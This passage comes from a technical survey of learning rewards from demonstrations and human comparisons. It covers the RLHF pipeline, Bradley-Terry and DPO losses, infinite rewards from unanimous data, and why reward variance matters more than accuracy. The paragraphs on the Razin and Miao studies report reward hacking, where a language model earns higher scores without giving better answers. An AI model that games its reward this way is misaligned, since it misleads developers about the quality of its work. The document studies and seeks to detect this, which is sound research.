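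For rewards with d parameters, the total regret is typically of order d, regardless of the number of rounds. Imperfect demonstrations add regret proportional to their total shortfall. For linear rewards, Gupta and colleagues' algorithm has a smaller regret bound, of order √d, and is faster when d is large. Dewasurendra's bound also covers nonlinear rewards, including some neural networks, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially with d. The vote doesn't have to match any single reward, so the learner can act well without estimating an objective.

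Dewasurendra tested a case with one unknown parameter, using film ratings from ten people. In each of 256 rounds, the learner chose from ten films and then saw which one the person had rated highest. The learner's total regret averaged 3.53, compared with 14.82 for the demonstrated choices and 7.74 for a learner that kept a single estimate. A model fitted to the ratings defined the true reward, so the test does not measure how well the learner predicts what people enjoy.

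*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies which problems are learnable this way. When each question has one correct answer, any class of rules that is learnable from perfect labels is also learnable when no rule in the class fits all the labels, but this does not always hold when questions have several correct answers.

### From small problems to a language model

The linear programmes had at most a few thousand state-action pairs, and the controller only had to find the best action under a quadratic cost. For a language model, the feasible set is simple, because adding a word to a text has a known result, but the forward problem is hard, because there are far too many possible answers to find the one with the highest reward exactly.

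Kim and colleagues replaced their linear programme with a loss that penalizes violated constraints, and used that loss to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model learned an advantage score, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The tasks were arithmetic questions that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five artificial demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others.

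The researchers then measured how often the score ranked a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The new method's score did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. But the new method also used an example of bad behaviour, an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool, and the maximum entropy objective does not use such examples.

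The guarantees for the linear programme do not cover this version, which enforces the constraints only approximately and only on sampled data. The test also did not involve solving the forward problem, because the score was used only to compare two given answers. Kim and colleagues did not train a model to produce high-scoring answers.

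## Reward models trained on comparisons: scale, ties and misplaced accuracy

Developers of language models often learn a reward from human comparisons and then train the language model to earn it, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They describe three stages:

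1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good answers that people wrote. The result is the starting model.
2. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the starting model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began.

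In one of the survey's examples, a person asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of features φ(x,y), and the score is r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y). A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 features. Training usually adjusts these features along with θ, whereas delay and toll are fixed in advance.

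### A comparison is a choice between two options

Each comparison is a small forward problem whose feasible set contains only the two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit model with two options, assumes that choices are noisy. If z = r(x,w) − r(x,l) is the lead of answer w over answer l, the probability of choosing w is

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and the loss is −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

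The same formula follows from the logistic Fenchel-Young loss. With rewards in place of costs and only two options, that loss is log(e^r(x,w) + e^r(x,l)) − r(x,w), which simplifies to log(1 + e^(−z)). *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) derives this loss from the entropy of a two-way choice. Without the entropy term, the loss is max(0, −z), the suboptimality loss.

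The third stage is also a regularized forward problem. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers. If π can be any distribution, the solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Rearranging this formula gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, substitutes that expression into the logistic loss, so it can train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

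Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the comparisons. It doesn't affect the third stage either, because Z(x) cancels the added amount.

### Unanimous comparisons have no finite reward

If a traveller only ever takes B, no finite weights maximize the likelihood. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same problem arises when a language model is trained on human preferences. When everyone prefers one answer to another, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, so the formula above gives the rejected answer a probability of zero for any β, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has no effect.

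Small samples often look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, five comparisons will all favour it about a third of the time. Data for reward models typically includes only one comparison per pair, in which case the observed preference is always unanimous.

This theorem also applies to large networks. If a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights in its final layer lowers the loss further, however complicated the earlier layers are. In practice, developers regularize reward models and stop training early, which keeps the scores finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects the usual procedure and that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. But the scale of the rewards then depends partly on when training stops, which matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the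 trained model as halving β.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization, scores an answer by the probability that people prefer it to a random alternative. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the score stays finite. If two answers are equally common and all annotators prefer the same one, the scores are 3/4 and 1/4, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. If the starting model also gives both answers equally often, the new model gives the preferred one 62% of the time for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would give the preferred answer 100% of the time for both values of β.

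A loss with a margin, such as the quadratic Fenchel-Young loss, also keeps the scores finite, but the loss rather than the data then determines how far the preferred option's score exceeds the other's.

Later work replaces the logistic formula in other parts of the procedure. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) trains the language model by least squares, so that changes in the relative probability of two answers match the difference in their rewards. The target is finite whenever the rewards are, but the rewards may still come from a Bradley-Terry model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) adds training on numerical ratings and proves that reducing the squared error in the scores lowers a bound on ranking errors. Ratings might also fix the scale of the rewards, although the proof does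 not cover this.

The accuracy of estimated reward differences also depends on which answers are compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that an error in a preference probability p produces an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward difference. An error of one percentage point shifts the difference by 0.04 when p is 50% and by about 1 when p is 99%. They therefore recommend comparing answers of similar quality, but they also assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when answers differ more. If that is right, the most reliable comparisons provide the least information about the size of the reward difference.

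### Correct rankings that barely separate the answers

A reward model's usual test score is its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a language model can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. Training speed also depends on the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among answers the language model is likely to give.

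Suppose an assistant recommends routes A and B 49.5% of the time each and C the remaining 1%. The true weights on delay and toll are (1, 1.5), so A, B and C cost 4, 3.5 and 6. A reward model with weights (1, 1.99) gives costs of 4, 3.99 and 7.96. It ranks the routes correctly, but it makes B only 0.01 cheaper than A instead of 0.5.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the assistant starts shifting from A to B at a speed proportional to that lead. Learning is therefore 50 times slower than with the true reward. Rescaling both sets of rewards to the same range doesn't help, because C takes up most of the range, and learning is then about 80 times slower with the learned reward. Longer training doesn't solve the problem either, because with β = 0.1, the best policy under the learned reward recommends B only 52.5% of the time, compared with 99.3%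 under the true one.

Razin and colleagues prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but still improves the policy quickly, because it scores one good answer far above the rest.

To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences, so the researchers knew the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting model's own answers and answers from a public data set. They also compressed the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated answers less. The table shows three of the five models and the two versions of the true reward:

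| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on the public data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public data set | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. During the first few passes through the data, one learned reward worked better than the true one. After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the researchers built the compressed one to have low variance.

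The warning about ties in inverse optimization also applies to reward models, but the theorems behind it do not generally carry over. In inverse optimization, a tie is harmful because the solver may return the wrong decision, and any positive lead for the correct decision removes that danger. A language model solves its forward problem gradually and under a penalty, so a small lead can be almost as bad as a tie. The older result does apply to best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This method solves the forward problem exactly over the N options, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

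### Small average errors and large losses

Training also changes which answers the reward model has to judge. Suppose an assistant almost always recommends B, with a true reward of −3, but one answer in 10,000 recommends a flooded road with a true reward of −10. The reward model scores B correctly and gives the flooded road 0. Its average error on the starting model's answers is only 0.001. The loss after training depends on the penalty:

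| β | Answers that recommend the flooded road | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 69% | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 7.0 |

At β = 0.3, the assistant recommends the flooded road about 6,900 times as often as before, and the average error grows by the same factor. A low error on the training data therefore does not guarantee low regret. Setting β to 1 avoids this but also limits useful changes. An assistant that starts by recommending A and B equally often, with correct rewards of −4 for A and −3.5 for B, would then recommend B only 62% of the time.

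The experiment by Razin and colleagues shows a milder version of this problem. Of the five reward models, the one trained on the public data set was the most accurate on that data set but the least accurate on the answers it had to score during the language model's training. Such reward models worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the language model earns higher scores without giving better answers.

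Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for signs of reward hacking inside the reward model. They trained its internal representation to discard information that did not help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 data sets, hacked answers consistently lay far from the starting model's answers in this representation. Penalizing that distance improved the results, as judged by GPT-4, and they argue that it leaves more room for useful changes than penalizing each word's probability. GPT-4 also identified the hacked answers, so the evidence depends heavily on its judgment. An unusually good answer could also lie far from the starting model's answers.

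A guarantee from classification carries over, but it covers accuracy, not regret. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use the fact that minimizing the logistic loss over all possible pairwise predictors also maximizes accuracy. If the loss exceeds its minimum by e, accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2e), which is ten percentage points when e is 0.005. For DPO, accuracy here means how often training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both answers can still become less likely, so Wills and colleagues do not treat this accuracy as a full measure of quality.

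### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, since the aim is to find good ones. The Bradley-Terry model is trained to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, which may be harder than necessary. Sun and colleagues instead label each answer as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier on these labels, and use its log-odds as the reward.

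Best-of-N sampling only needs a reward model that ranks the options correctly, but training with a penalty also depends on the size of the reward differences. For example, the weights (1, 1.99) rank the routes correctly, but an assistant trained this way still chooses A and B almost equally often.

Knowing the order of the rewards can also be insufficient for choosing the best setting when one setting affects many answers. Suppose a language model must use the same tone for two kinds of question. A cautious tone earns a reward of 6 on both, while a bold tone earns 10 on one and 0 on the other. The cautious tone has the higher average, 6 compared with 5. Squaring the rewards preserves their order but gives the bold tone the higher average, 50 compared with 36.

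Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will usually rank answers correctly by the true reward. The proof requires agreement above 85%, but in their numerical examples annotators label between 67.5% and 84.3% of pairs correctly. No model can agree with such labels more often than the labels are right, so the theorem doesn't cover those examples. Structured prediction still supports the narrower claim that a loss can recover the best decision without recovering θ.

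### Preferences that no reward fits

The consistency theorem for the logistic loss allows any pairwise predictor, but a reward model has to give each answer one score. Wills and colleagues express this restriction as a requirement that, for any three answers, the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first add up to zero.

People can violate this condition even if they agree on the order. Suppose 80% prefer B to A, 80% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures imply that 94% should prefer B to C. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts about 73% for each of the first two pairs and 87% for the third. More data or a larger network would not change these predictions. Wills and colleagues prove that greater capacity can remove the error from an inflexible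 score function but not the error from preferences that violate the condition.

How often annotators compare each pair also affects the result. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If annotators rarely compared B with C, the fitted probabilities would be close to 94% for that pair and 80% for the other two.

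Pukdee and colleagues also show that a developer can make the model fit by drawing the preferred and rejected answers independently from two sources. The learned reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the first source to its probability under the second, so it matches human preferences only if the choice of sources reflects them.

Combining annotators' preferences can leave no informative reward. Suppose three people rank the routes B-A-C, A-C-B and C-B-A. Each ranking fits some reward, but in the pooled data two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer C to B. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three routes the same reward, which is a degenerate objective. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) likewise argues that pooled preferences may fit no single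 reward even if a network's features preserve every difference between answers.

Whether such a fit is a problem depends on why the annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that all annotators perceive one true reward, each with a random personal bias. This is the economists' logit model with bias in place of unseen costs. If the annotators instead want different things, their disagreement is not an error that averaging can remove. Sahu and Wells address part of this problem by training for the worst mixture of preferences within a chosen distance of the data. Their method outperformed earlier ones on mixtures absent from its training data, but it still produces one policy for everyone.

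DPO can fail even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the language model can represent only some rewards. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter t and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so it can represent only rewards of the form (a, −a, 0), up to an added constant.

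If annotators compare only the first and third answers, the true difference of 1 gives a = 1. The model then favours the first answer over the second, although the second is the best. With β = 10, training lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.97. If the annotators compared all three pairs equally often, a would be about −0.43 and the model would favour the best answer. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can represent more rewards. In their tests on language models, this version consistently predicted held-out preferences better than DPO.

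The warning about misspecification therefore applies fully to reward models trained on comparisons, but the consistency theorem applies only if a single reward fits the preferences and the network can represent that reward.

### What the theorems require of a large network

Some theorems cover neural networks or the trained policy, but under conditions that large models are unlikely to meet. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model approaches the true reward differences as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Their error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(s + d)), where s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, s/(s + d) is about 0.001, so halving the bound would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much data. Reward models learn usefully from far less, which suggests that they use structure the theorem doesn't account for.

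Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, instead bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. With n training prompts, their bound shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that the features are fixed, the reward is linear in them and the true rewards of the training answers are known, so it does not account for errors in the reward model. They also give a condition under which training recovers the true weights exactly. With 4,096 features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, meeting that condition would take at least 200 trillion prompts. They derive the 1/√n rate from a weaker assumption, that the training prompts gradually cover the features of new prompts.

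### Training rewards for the decisions they produce

In decision-focused learning, one would choose a reward model by how good a language model's answers are after training with it. This is difficult because computing decision regret requires true rewards, which comparisons don't supply, and because each test of a reward model requires training a language model.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to a small part of the reward. It keeps the usual training procedure but adds shaping rewards within each answer, and an outer search chooses their weights. For each set of weights, the method trains a language model, measures its average reward on validation prompts, and uses the result to pick the next set. The search does not have to differentiate through the training, but each trial takes a lot of computation. Any flaw in the measured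 reward also affects the choice of weights.

*DT²* (2026) notes that decision-focused methods for Markov decision processes generally need derivatives of the optimization, which can limit how complex the models are. It avoids this by training a simulator to rank a given set of policies correctly. The simulator represents the environment, not human preferences, so this is only a related approach.

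Razin and colleagues' results support testing a reward model together with the language model it will train. They used four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on a standard accuracy benchmark, to train several language models. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement varied by language model. Training with the lowest-scoring reward model, which had the highest reward variance, raised that model's own reward the most, but its inaccuracy kept the true reward from rising as much.
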